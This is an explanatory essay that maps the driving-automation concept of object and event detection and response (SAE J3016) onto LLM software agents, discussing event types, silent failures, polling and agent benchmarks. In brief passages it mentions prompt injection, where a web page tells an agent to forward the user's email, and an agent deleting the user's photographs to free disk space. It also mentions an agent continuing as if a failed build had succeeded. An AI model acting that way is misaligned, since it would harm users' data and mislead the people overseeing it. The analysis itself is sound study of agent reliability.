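# Object and Event Detection and Response in Driving, and Its Counterpart in Software Agents

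## The driving task, driving levels and how a software agent works

Object and event detection and response (OEDR) is the work of watching the road while driving and reacting to what appears on it. If a ball rolls into the road between two parked cars, whoever is driving has to see it, recognise it, allow for a child who may run after it, get ready to brake, and brake. In some cars, the person behind the wheel still does all of this while the car steers and keeps its speed. Engineers who classify driving automation treat that as support for a human driver. If the car does the OEDR as well, they treat it as automated driving.

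Software agents also have to respond to events. A software agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools or operating a computer and reading the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to build a program from its source code, and the build stops halfway with a disk-full error. The agent may free some space and start again, stop and tell the user, or continue as if the build had worked. In the last case, every later step relies on a program that is missing or out of date.

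What does OEDR consist of for a software agent, and how well do agents do it? Driving automation levels are also divided into two groups by who watches the road, and it is not obvious whether levels for software agents should be divided by who watches the agent's work.

### The dynamic driving task

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. It first issued J3016 in 2014 and prepared the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Earlier editions described watching the road in somewhat different words. J3016 sets no requirements, so a car cannot pass or fail it. The British Standards Institution lists ISO's version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy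 and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

J3016 starts from the dynamic driving task (DDT), which is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. The definition draws on J. A. Michon's division of driving into three kinds of effort, published in 1985. Strategic effort is planning the trip, including whether, when and where to go and by which route. Tactical effort is moving through traffic, such as deciding whether to overtake, choosing a speed or checking the mirrors. Operational effort consists of the split-second corrections to steering, brake and accelerator that a practised driver makes without thinking. The DDT includes tactical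 and operational effort but not strategic effort, so even a car that does all its own driving normally goes where a person has told it to go.

SAE International lists six subtasks:

1. Steering.
2. Accelerating and braking.
3. Monitoring the driving environment, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response (OEDR).
4. Carrying out the response (OEDR).
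5. Planning manoeuvres.
6. Making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

Subtasks 3 and 4 together make up OEDR. The example of the ball in the road involves both, and then subtask 2, because the response is to brake.

One stage of OEDR can fail while the others work. In one of J3016's examples, a driverless vehicle detects an object in its lane that appears too big to drive over, and stops. A person at a remote site looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to go on. The vehicle detected the object and responded sensibly to something large and unknown, but it did not classify the object.

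When a machine does the driving, SAE International also counts events that arise from the system's own actions or their outcomes, such as an undiagnosed error or a change in the system's state. This fits software agents rather well. For example, an agent's own command may fill the disk.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a manufacturer designed a system to work in, including road type, weather, light, speed and region. One example in J3016 is a vehicle designed to operate only on a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. When conditions no longer satisfy the ODD, the vehicle has reached an ODD exit, which the system may have to detect itself. A motorway feature that needs visible lane lines might use a map or the car ahead to get through a short stretch of faded paint, but if the lines stay hidden for longer, it has to ask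 the user to take over. The system therefore has to determine when a temporary problem has become a real change of conditions.

Fallback is what the user or the system does after an ODD exit or a failure that affects the driving. A person performing the fallback may continue driving by hand if the car still works. A system performing it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may pull onto the hard shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help, or it may only stop in its lane. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system that can drive cannot necessarily perform the fallback.

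### The six levels

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of this work.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | OEDR | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | n/a |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
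| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The OEDR column changes from "Driver" to "System" between Levels 2 and 3. The motion-control column stays the same, because a Level 2 car already steers, accelerates and brakes. In the fallback column, only the person's role changes. At Level 3 the person no longer has to watch the road, but must be able to react when the car issues a request to intervene. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 the person does not have to react either.

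A parking example in J3016 shows how much the OEDR column matters in assigning a level. A driver gets out near a parking space and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. When a dog walks into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops. Although the driver is outside the car and touches neither the wheel nor the pedals, this is a Level 2 feature and the driver is still driving, because the driver was the one watching for the dog.

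The word "Driver" in that column is a little imprecise, because Level 1 and 2 systems do some detecting. Adaptive cruise control senses the vehicle ahead and slows down for it. SAE International calls this "limited OEDR" because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events. The driver has to complete the OEDR by catching whatever the system misses. Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed whatever happens on the road, so it remains at Level 0. Software agents also detect some events, and a person supervising one likewise has to complete the detecting, without always knowing which part the agent has covered.

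Cars of most levels are on the road. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a January 2026 reference article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists BMW, Ford and Tesla as makers of Level 2 cars. Honda was the first to sell a Level 3 car, in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz followed in 2023. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was the first to offer rides in Level 4 taxis, in 2020. No system had reached Level 5 by the start of 2026.

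A level describes the roles that a design assigns to the human and the system, whether or not they perform those roles well. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, and the feature is still Level 3. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International says that no set of tests could establish it conclusively. It also treats the numbers as names, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and there is no Level 2.5. Levels apply to features, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 4 feature for the car park.

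*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, summarizes the division as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". It treats a level together with an ODD as a promise that the developer makes to the public. A promise about who will watch doesn't measure how well they watch, and their performance can fall far short of it. If the scheme applies to software agents at all, it has the same gap there.

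### The loop of a software agent

Coding agents are a good place to begin because nearly everything they receive is text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's Codex CLI as a software agent that runs on the user's machine and changes software there. A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that people operate by typing commands. Codex CLI combines a language model, which produces text, with an ordinary program around the model, which runs commands and passes text back and forth.

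InfoQ (2026) describes the cycle a software agent follows. The program surrounding the model puts the user's request and background information into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model's output may include a tool call, such as a command to run. The program runs the tool, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message for the user.

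The cycle runs from goal to action to observation to the next action. The observation is what the agent receives after a step. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) describes three parts of the observation for a command: its normal output, its error output, and its exit code, a number that is zero by convention when the command has succeeded. Some commands first need approval, and if it is refused, the model also receives the refusal. Codex sends the full history with every request because it does not rely on OpenAI's servers to store the conversation between requests.

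In the disk-full case, the goal is a working program and the action is the build command. The observation might be several hundred lines of normal progress, one line with a "no space left on device" error, and a nonzero exit code. All of this enters the prompt, and the model produces the next action. That could be a command to list the largest files. It could also be a command to run the program's tests, which may well pass if an old copy of the program from last week is still on disk.

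Other agents work from pictures of a screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers who want its Claude models to operate a computer, describes much the same cycle. The model requests an action, such as a left click at given screen coordinates, and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result. This exchange, which the documentation calls the "agent loop", repeats without further input from the user until the model returns a text reply and requests no further action. The model can also request a short batch of actions in one response, such as click, type, then take a screenshot, which the application runs in order. In that case the typing takes place before the model has received any picture of what the click did.

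The two kinds overlap. According to AWS's *Configure an Amazon Bedrock Agent to complete tasks with computer use tools*, an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service can take screen captures, edit text files and run Linux commands. But the same event can look quite different in each. A full disk produces an exit code on the command line, which a simple program could check, but on a screen it may be a small grey box in one corner that the model has to pick out from the rest of the screenshot.

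An agent's observation is distinct from the environment state, which is how the files, pages, services and accounts actually are, whether or not the agent has received information about them. A driver's observations can also be incomplete, since a parked van can hide a child. The problem is greater for an agent because it receives only what its tools return, and mostly at the moments when they return something.

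The driving terms map fairly directly onto the loop. The user's goal is the strategic part. Reading an observation and working out what kind of event it contains corresponds to subtask 3, and taking the next action in response to that event corresponds to subtask 4. An agent's ODD would be the kinds of task, tools and systems for which its developers designed it. A minimal risk condition would be a state in which the agent can stop without leaving damage behind, such as a half-finished change to a database. The person's role varies more than in a car. Some users approve each command before it runs, some skim the log while they do something else, and some come back when the agent has finished. People disagree about whether these arrangements count as levels in the driving sense.

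Software agents face a risk, called prompt injection, that has no good counterpart in driving. An agent's observations enter the same prompt as the user's instructions, so whoever writes a web page or file can include text meant to give the agent orders. This is one of the risks for which AWS advises developers to isolate the model from sensitive systems.

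## How the driving standard changed its account of watching the road

The first edition of J3016, from January 2014, sorted the levels by who monitors the driving environment. The editions since 2016 sort them by who performs OEDR, which includes responding as well as monitoring. The levels kept their numbers and basic meanings, but the change was substantive because the old wording was wrong about what driver-assistance systems do. The new wording only partly fixes the error.

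### The 2014 table

In 2013, the German Federal Highway Research Institute and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) each published a set of levels of driving automation. SAE International largely adopted the German set and added full automation as a sixth level. It objected to NHTSA's loose wording and inclusion of features such as anti-lock brakes and stability control, which act only briefly in an emergency.

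SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a two-page summary of the first edition, includes a table with a column called "Monitoring of Driving Environment". The entry is "Human driver" for Levels 0 to 2 and "System" for Levels 3 to 5. Banners across the table repeat this division, with "Human driver monitors the driving environment" above the lower group. According to the accompanying text, the key distinction is that the human performs part of the dynamic driving task (DDT) at Level 2 and the system performs all of it at Level 3. Someone who read only the banners would think the two levels differed only in who monitors the environment.

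The 2014 summary also classes monitoring the vehicle and roadway as operational work, like steering and braking, and responding to events as tactical work, like deciding when to change lanes. The table has a column for monitoring but none for responding, so it doesn't show that the human still had to respond to events at Level 2. That requirement comes from the definition, which leaves the human "all remaining aspects" of the DDT.

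Even in 2014 the wording was a little awkward. The table lists sensing the road as the human's job, but the Level 1 and Level 2 definitions describe systems that steer or change speed "using information about the driving environment", which a system can't do without sensing the road.

### The 2016 change

In September 2016 SAE International replaced the monitoring column with one for object and event detection and response. It also changed the banners to divide the levels by whether the driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task or the system performs all of it. The revised standard classed both detecting and responding as "operational and tactical". That seems right, since braking for a ball is a split-second reaction, while slowing because children are playing on the pavement is more of a judgement.

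Including the response matters for systems that detect hazards but don't act on them. A Level 2 car might detect every hazard on a motorway but only sound a chime, leaving the braking to the driver. Under the 2014 column, its manufacturer could argue that the car monitors the environment and therefore belongs at Level 3. The OEDR column rules out this argument because the driver still carries out the response.

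The origin of the term OEDR is less clear. SAE International says its 2016 updates drew on lessons from two research projects, the European AdaptIVe consortium and the Automated Vehicle Research consortium of the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) in the United States, whose final report was still awaiting publication. It doesn't credit either project with the term. It notes that detection, recognition, classification and response form a continuum "often cited in the driver workload literature", which suggests that these concepts are older than the standard. It is unclear whether CAMP was the first to group them under one name.

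In the 2018 edition, SAE International kept the definition of OEDR and the column unchanged. It introduced "driver support feature" as a general term for Level 1 and Level 2 features, which support a driver without replacing one. In 2021 it added the labels "Driver Support" and "Automated Driving" beside the two halves of the table.

### Limited and complete OEDR

The phrase "the human monitors" wrongly implies that only the human monitors the driving environment, when some driving features do too. A lane-centring feature, for example, has to detect the lane lines so that it can steer continuously to keep the car between them. Adaptive cruise control has to detect the car ahead.

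Since 2016, SAE International has distinguished limited from complete OEDR. A Level 1 feature automates either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature automates both. Each performs only the limited OEDR that goes with what it automates, and leaves the driver to catch the events it misses. From Level 3 up, the system performs complete OEDR. "Complete" means that the design leaves no part of the OEDR to a person while the system is driving, not that the system is faultless.

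Some systems detect and respond to events but do not count as driving automation. Automatic emergency braking senses an obstacle and brakes for it, but SAE International counts a system as driving automation only if it performs its part of the DDT on a sustained basis, both during events and between them. A car with only emergency braking is therefore at Level 0, where the driver performs the entire DDT "even when enhanced by active safety systems".

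SAE International's treatment of lane lines is somewhat inconsistent. Its definition of steering control includes detecting where the car is relative to the lane boundaries, which would make line detection part of steering. But SAE International also lists lane markings among the external events that call for a response, which would make line detection part of OEDR. Until 2018 the standard had a matching note that speed control includes detecting the vehicle ahead. In 2021 SAE International replaced that note with one about driving forwards and in reverse but kept the one about lanes, without giving a specific reason.

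The 2021 table still lists "Driver" under OEDR at Levels 1 and 2, although the system performs limited OEDR according to the notes for both levels. Under steering and speed, the entry for Level 1 is "Driver and System", because the system controls one and the driver controls the other. The same entry under OEDR would have been more accurate at Levels 1 and 2.

One reasonable defence of the entry "Driver" is that it is safer as an instruction. At Level 1, a driver using adaptive cruise control knows that they have to steer, but nobody gives them a list of the events that the system's OEDR will miss. If the table said "Driver and System", some drivers might relax about events that the system does not handle. However, SAE International's first guiding principle for J3016 is to be descriptive rather than normative, and an entry chosen for its effect on drivers would not fit that principle well.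 The more charitable reading is that the column describes who has to *complete* the OEDR, which is the verb in the Level 2 definition.

A table of agent levels would have the same problem. An agent that frees space after a disk-full error and restarts the build has done part of the OEDR itself, even if the user is reading every line.

### Four kinds of monitoring

"Monitoring" was also too broad a word because there are several things to monitor. Since 2016, J3016 has distinguished four, and the job of monitoring each one moves from the person to the system at a different point.

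| What is monitored | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Useful mainly at Level 2 | Useful | Little need |
| The driving environment | Driver, while the system does limited OEDR | System | System |
| The vehicle's performance | Driver, who should at least be receptive to faults | Nobody has to monitor; the user must be receptive to evident faults | System |
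| The automation's performance | Driver | System | System |

Monitoring the user means assessing whether the person is performing their role. SAE International expects manufacturers to use this monitoring mostly to counter misuse, including complacency from relying on a system too much. SAE sees little need for it at Level 1, where field evidence showed no significant misuse, or from Level 4 up, where the system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself.

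Monitoring the driving environment is the part of OEDR that runs from detection through preparing a response. It does not require watching the road constantly, since ordinary drivers look at the scene often enough to drive competently while also tuning the radio or reading signs.

Monitoring the vehicle's performance means looking for faults in the car. In one of J3016's examples, a faulty brake caliper pulls a car slightly to the left whenever it brakes in stop-and-go traffic. If a Level 2 feature is on, the driver notices the drift and corrects it or switches the feature off. A Level 4 system detects the drift, corrects it and continues in a reduced "limp-home" mode until the car reaches a minimal risk condition.

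The remaining kind is monitoring the automation's performance, which means checking whether the system is doing its share properly. In practice one person does this while also watching the road, and the two are easy to confuse. SAE International seems to have confused them in 2016. Its example was a person using a Level 2 parking feature who watches the car's path to ensure that it is free of pedestrians and obstacles, which is monitoring the environment. In 2018 it rewrote the example so that the person watches the path to ensure that the feature is responsive to pedestrians and obstacles.

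With a software agent, a person can more easily monitor the automation without monitoring the environment. Someone can read the agent's log closely, find each command sensible, and never look at the files the commands changed. That person is relying on the agent to monitor the environment.

### Supervising and receptivity

In J3016, supervising means monitoring a Level 1 or Level 2 feature, responding when the feature does something inappropriate, and completing the rest of the dynamic driving task (DDT). For example, when adaptive cruise control is operating in a curve, a driver who checks that the system is keeping a proper gap to the car ahead is monitoring its performance, while a driver who notices that it isn't keeping the gap and brakes is supervising. Since 2016, SAE International has warned against using "monitoring" in place of "supervising".

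Receptivity requires less than monitoring. In J3016, a receptive person can be relied on to turn their attention to a signal when it comes. Someone who hears a fire alarm and leaves the building was receptive to the alarm but wasn't necessarily monitoring it. A driver using adaptive cruise control has to monitor both the road and the system rather than wait for an alert.

A Level 3 user has to be receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures, for which the system may issue no request. If a front tyre bursts, the user feels the car pull hard to one side and has to take over. If the glass falls out of a side mirror on a clear motorway, the user need not notice, because the failure is not apparent and does not affect the driving.

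A serious fault that the user can't feel and the system doesn't monitor could therefore go unnoticed at Level 3. SAE International partly acknowledges this when it explains that a Level 3 system must hand over whenever the user asks because the vehicle may have a fault, such as a broken suspension component, that the system isn't monitoring. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, for example until it has steered the car safely out of a fast, closely spaced convoy.

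The 2016 and 2018 editions had a note under receptivity, "Monitoring includes receptivity," but in the same editions SAE International wrote that being receptive "is not a form of monitoring". Both statements can be true, since people who are monitoring will presumably also react to an alarm, but people can react to an alarm without monitoring anything. However, "includes" could also suggest that receptivity is a kind of monitoring, which would mean that a Level 3 user does some monitoring. The 2021 edition keeps the fire alarm example but drops the note. SAE International says the revision as a whole clarifies misunderstood concepts, especially for non-native English speakers, but doesn't discuss this deletion.

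The 2021 edition also limited requests to intervene to Level 3 systems. In the 2016 and 2018 editions, a Level 4 system could issue such a request, and the user was free to ignore it. A Level 4 car may still alert the person in the driver's seat that the motorway is about to end, but that person is a passenger, and if they are asleep the car performs the fallback itself. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), which announced the new edition, lists the clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes.

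A user who reads an agent's output as it appears and stops the agent when it goes wrong is supervising. A user who does other work until the agent asks a question is at most receptive. In the disk-full case, being receptive is enough if the agent stops and reports the error, but not if the agent carries on as if the build had worked, because the user then gets no alert.

### The minimal risk condition

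J3016 also changed its definition of a minimal risk condition. In 2016 and 2018 it was "a condition" to which a user or a system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not be completed. In 2021 SAE International made it a "stable, stopped condition" and replaced "completed" with "continued". A faulty car driving home at low speed might have met the older definition but does not meet the new one.

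J3016's expectations of drivers changed earlier. In the 2016 edition, a driver at Level 1 or 2 "may or may not" reach a minimal risk condition after a fault. Since the 2018 edition, drivers have been expected to do so as needed. That edition also separates the user's fallback from the system's, and only the user has the option to keep driving.

A car that has stopped has not necessarily reached a minimal risk condition. Suppose traffic clears on a motorway, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature asks the user to take over, and the user doesn't respond. The car may then stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. In 2021 SAE International defined this separately as a "failure mitigation strategy" and attributed it to the vehicle, since the automated driving system has already disengaged. A working Level 4 system that stops the car in the same place may have reached a minimal risk condition, because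 the driving system itself made the stop.

For agents, "stable" is probably the harder part of the definition to meet. Almost any agent can stop, but one that stops halfway through renaming a folder of files may leave the folder in a worse state than if it had never started or had finished.

### The current text

The 2021 edition is still the published one. ISO's catalogue lists ISO/SAE PAS 22736 (a "publicly available specification"), the text ISO shares with SAE International, as Edition 1 of August 2021. It is technically equivalent to J3016, with a different number and name and minor editorial differences.

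The joint text by ISO and SAE International is being revised. One standards catalogue lists it as "to be revised", with a start date of June 2023 and a completion date of 30 October 2025, but neither that catalogue nor ISO's shows a newer edition. The planned replacement is numbered ISO/SAE CD TS 22736, where "CD" means committee draft and "TS" means technical specification. The ISO working group that prepared the 2021 text with SAE International's committee is also responsible for the replacement.

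## What a software agent has to notice, and when it can notice it

External events in SAE International's standard include other vehicles, traffic signs and lane markings. For a software agent, an event is anything in its environment, such as the disk-full error, that calls for a response from whoever is doing the task. The table sorts events into seven classes and gives each a rough driving counterpart.

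| Event | Signal the agent gets | Driving counterpart | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | Explicit text, often with a nonzero exit code | A warning light on the dashboard | Find the cause, then fix it or report it |
| Silent failure | None, or a result that looks normal but is wrong | A speedometer that reads too low | Check the result another way before using it |
| Changed page | A new layout, price or form at the next look | Roadworks missing from the map | Read the page afresh and adjust the plan |
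| Unexpected file | An unfamiliar name in a listing, or a refusal to overwrite | An object lying in the lane | Find out what it is and whose it is before touching it |
| Another party's edit | Often none until the agent reads the file or record again | A car that moves into a gap the driver has just checked | Read again, keep the other party's work, redo what relied on the old version |
| Hostile text | Instructions inside a page, file or tool result | A forged road sign | Don't follow it, and tell the user |
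| Exhausted budget (time, money or steps) | A warning, a refused request, or a run that simply ends | A nearly empty fuel tank | Stop in a stable state while some budget is left, and report what remains |

Roadworks and the fuel tank are fairly good matches, but three of the other counterparts are poor.

When a car brakes, its wheel sensors show whether it has slowed down, whatever the brake controller reports. An agent that saves a customer record often has only the tool's reply to go on. If the reply is "saved" but the record is unchanged, the error can go unnoticed until somebody reads the record back.

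A software agent's completed steps can also need attention, because a colleague working in the same document can overwrite a paragraph that the agent finished an hour ago. By contrast, other drivers can take the gap ahead of a car, but they can't undo the distance it has already covered.

Of the things a software agent has to notice, hostile text has the weakest counterpart in driving. J3016 mentions a police officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign, and treats this as a condition the driving system senses, not as remote driving. An impostor with a loudspeaker would be closer to prompt injection than a forged sign is. But the impostor could only affect the driving, whereas a sentence on a web page might tell an agent to forward the user's email.

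*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) surveys agent failures from the operator's standpoint. Like the table, it includes failed tool calls, malicious tool outputs and floods of messages between agents that use up resources. It also includes a model's own false statements, which the table leaves out because they don't arise in the environment. In one example, similar to the disk-full case, a coding agent's build process may finish and still leave a program with bugs or missing functions, so a finished build doesn't prove success. An operator can discover this afterwards from the logs, but the agent has to discover it during the work.

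### Loud and silent events

The kind of signal probably matters more than the class of event. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides events that the agent did not cause by what the agent learns of them. A loud event comes with an explicit notice. A silent event comes without one, so the agent has to discover it with its tools. A partial observation reveals only some of the change. An example would be a message that a flight has moved but not its new time.

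Agents handle tool failures much better when the tool returns an error message than when it returns a plausible but wrong value. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents on both kinds of failure in long tasks with a large collection of tools. No agent passed an error message on as input to a later tool, but agents reused wrong values in 42.2% of cases overall. GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 75.5%. Even after an error message, agents sometimes still looked for tools that would use the output the failed tool should have produced.

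*When Tools Fail* (2026) supports this with ToolMaze, a benchmark in which agents have to recover from broken tools. Recovery rates were 37.15% lower after silent failures than after explicit errors, which the paper attributes to agents trusting corrupted outputs too much. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes ToolMaze's two silent failure modes. In one, only the first call to a tool returns a bad result, so the agent can call it again. In the other, every call does, so the agent has to use another source or tell the user.

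### Four stages, and why their errors multiply

The disk-full case can go wrong at four stages, each of which depends on the one before:

1. The event reaches an observation. The build tool prints "no space left on device", but the program around the model may shorten long outputs and cut that line.
2. The agent notices it. The line may be in the prompt and make no difference to the model's next action, a particular danger when a long output buries the warning.
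3. The agent classifies it correctly. The model may take the error for a fault in the source code and start rewriting a file.
4. The agent responds suitably. The model may correctly conclude that the disk is full, then free space by deleting the user's photographs.

J3016 has no separate entry for the first stage, but separating it is useful for agents because the remedies differ. A better model may notice more of what it receives, but it can't notice a line it never received. Getting that line to the model takes better tools, a better surrounding program or more frequent checks.

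The surrounding program can also add false information to the history. In the tests for *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, models sometimes wrote several tool calls in one reply. ToolMaze's program ran only the first call but stored the whole reply, so the model later received a history that included calls that never ran. The researchers changed the program to store each reply only up to its first call, deleted the affected runs and ran them again.

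Let p₁ be the probability that an event reaches an observation, p₂ the probability that the agent notices it given that it has, p₃ the probability that it classifies the event correctly given that it has noticed, and p₄ the probability that it responds suitably given a correct classification. The chance of getting through all four stages is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

and the chance of handling ten such events in a row is P¹⁰. Modest error rates add up quickly.

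| Success at each stage | One event | Ten events in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 96% |

For a single event, the probabilities can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent, because each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. The last column assumes that the ten events are independent and have the same chance of success.

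Real events are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 66% of runs handled every event and the other 34% handled none. The average for one event would still be 66%, but the chance of handling ten in a row would also be 66%, instead of 1.5%. Agents are probably somewhere in between, since a model that reads outputs carefully at one step will tend to do so at the next. One missed event can also cause others, for example when an agent tests a program that was never built. These later misses don't lower the chance of ten successes, because the first miss has already ended the streak, but they make the failed runs worse.

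P can be lower than the actual rate of good results, because the product leaves out those that an agent reaches by habit. For example, an agent that saves its work every few minutes is fairly well prepared to run out of budget, even if it doesn't notice the budget running down.

P cannot exceed the smallest of the four probabilities. An agent that receives half the events will handle at most half of them by this route, however good the model is. The silent failures in PlanBench-XL and ToolMaze are partly failures of the first stage, because a plausible wrong value may contain no sign of a fault. Reading the same value more carefully wouldn't always help, but querying another source might.

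### Seeing one step at a time

A car's cameras and radar sample the road many times a second, whether or not the driving system needs the data. A software agent mostly sees what it requests. When it reads a file, it gets the text as it stood at that moment and learns nothing more about the file until it reads it again. If an event happens between two observations and has left no trace by the later one, the agent never sees it.

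Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a hotel room, where somebody else takes the room after the agent checks that it is free. The observation was correct when the agent made it but out of date by the time the agent tried to book. In a similar case with a meeting room, they point out that losing the room does not entitle the agent to move the meeting. The agent has to change its plan while still following the user's request.

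The agent can sometimes check whether an earlier result still holds without redoing the work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the rule that a result remains valid if nothing the agent read to produce it has changed since. If an agent summarised three files and one of them has a newer modification time, it needs to look at that file again. An ordinary program could make this comparison before every write. But the rule covers only what the agent read, so a new fourth file that belongs in the summary would not prompt a recheck unless the list of files counts as something the agent read.

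The gap between observations includes the time the model spends producing text. In the usual loop, nothing new enters the prompt while the model works out its next action, so a model that reasons for two minutes acts on information at least two minutes old. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes a way for some models to receive new input while they reason, without further training. In its tests, a model began a maths problem and received a missing detail or a correction while it was still reasoning, or began with an altered image that then changed. The models could use the new input, but the later it arrived, the less accurate they were. Accuracy fell somewhat faster for images, partly because the model had sometimes already answered. The method also depends on something sending the new input to the model.

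### Polling, notifications and waiting

An agent that has to catch an event but doesn't know when it will happen can check repeatedly, which programmers call polling. If it checks every T seconds and the change lasts, it will find the change after T/2 seconds on average and T at worst. If the change lasts only d seconds, and d is shorter than T, the chance of catching it is d/T. An agent that checks a page every five minutes has a one-in-five chance of seeing an offer that is up for one minute, so p₁ is 0.2, and improving the model will not raise it.

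Codex and many similar agents resend the whole history each time they check for changes, so the text the model has to process over a long wait grows roughly with the square of the number of checks, unless something trims or caches the history.

Notifications avoid this by having the environment alert the agent to events. Meta tested this approach on its Agents Research Environments platform, introduced in *ARE* (2025). Events on the platform happen on a schedule, whether or not the agent does anything. The program around the model adds any queued notifications to the prompt just before each step, so a message that arrives while the model is reasoning waits until the next step.

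The platform's designers also set which events the agent is notified of. At the lowest setting, it receives only the user's messages. The middle setting adds emails, chat messages, calendar changes and some updates on orders and cab rides, and the highest adds events such as new flat listings and discount codes. On the middle setting, an agent looking for a flat has to open the listings itself. The setting therefore changes p₁ for some events without changing the model.

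In one scenario on the platform, a user wants the agent to pass a streaming password to their father as soon as their mother sends it. The mother's reply arrives by email while the agent is searching the chat app, and a notification alerts the agent to it. Without the notification, an agent that polled only the chat app could have kept polling it indefinitely.

J3016's distinction between monitoring and receptivity also applies to software agents. An agent that polls is monitoring its environment, while one that relies on notifications is only receptive and can miss anything nobody thought to include in the notification settings.

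With a waiting tool, the agent names a condition and stops, and an ordinary program monitors the environment until the condition holds or time runs out. The agent is receptive in the meantime. This works well if the agent can name the event in advance, which it can for "a reply from my mother" but not for most rows in the table.

### When thinking takes time

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's platform to test agents on 1,120 scenarios in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps. People wrote 800 of them, and the researchers produced the other 320 by altering some of those. The clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one Time scenario, the agent has to message several colleagues about who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. In one Adaptability scenario, it has to update a calendar entry if a friend proposes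 a different time or property for a viewing.

The models date from 2025, so their scores don't reflect what the best agents can do now. The more interesting comparison is within one model, GPT-5, which ran at three settings for how much it reasons before acting. The table gives the share of scenarios it completed at each setting.

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Execution (long chains of actions) | Adaptability | Time |
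|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

More reasoning raised the scores on Execution and Adaptability but lowered the score on Time. When Froger and colleagues let the model think without using up simulated time, GPT-5 at the high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4% on Time, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could apparently work out what to do in about a third of the Time scenarios but was too slow to do it. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the test's design, because a few scenarios require several actions within a narrow window and the agent could make only one tool call per step.

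The scores for unexpected events were also low. The best score on Adaptability was 42.1%, by Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking. On the Noise scenarios, which add random tool failures and irrelevant events such as spam, the best was 35.4%. The test checks only actions that change something, so its scores don't show at which stage an agent failed, such as whether it never noticed the friend's message or noticed it but picked the wrong day.

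### Tests of waiting

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft previewed in October 2025, directly tests an agent's ability to wait. Its 100 tasks take place on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a job network and a share-trading site, where events follow a script. In one task, the agent must watch a jobs page, apply to any new role that mentions Kubernetes (software for running programs across many machines) and tell the user.

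In 38 tasks the agent only has to watch and report. In 42 it also has to act, for example by opening each conversation to check for an attachment. In the remaining 20 the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when the ten minutes end. Without those 20, an agent could score well by waiting nine and a half minutes and then reporting that the event had occurred.

The researchers gave three models either a sleep tool or a wait_for tool. The sleep tool pauses the agent for a set time, after which the agent has to check the page itself. The wait_for tool takes a condition in plain language, such as a new email arriving. A program then takes a text copy of the page every second and compares it with the starting copy. It sends only new changes to the model, which checks whether they meet the condition.

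| GPT-5.4 | wait_for | sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10 minutes | 75% | 68% |
| Watch and report | 92% | 76% |
| Watch and act | 50% | 60% |
| Event never happens | 95% | 70% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s |
| All tasks, up to 40 minutes | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost, up to 40 minutes | $0.48 | $4.65 |

The two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, completed between 46% and 49% of the tasks with either tool.

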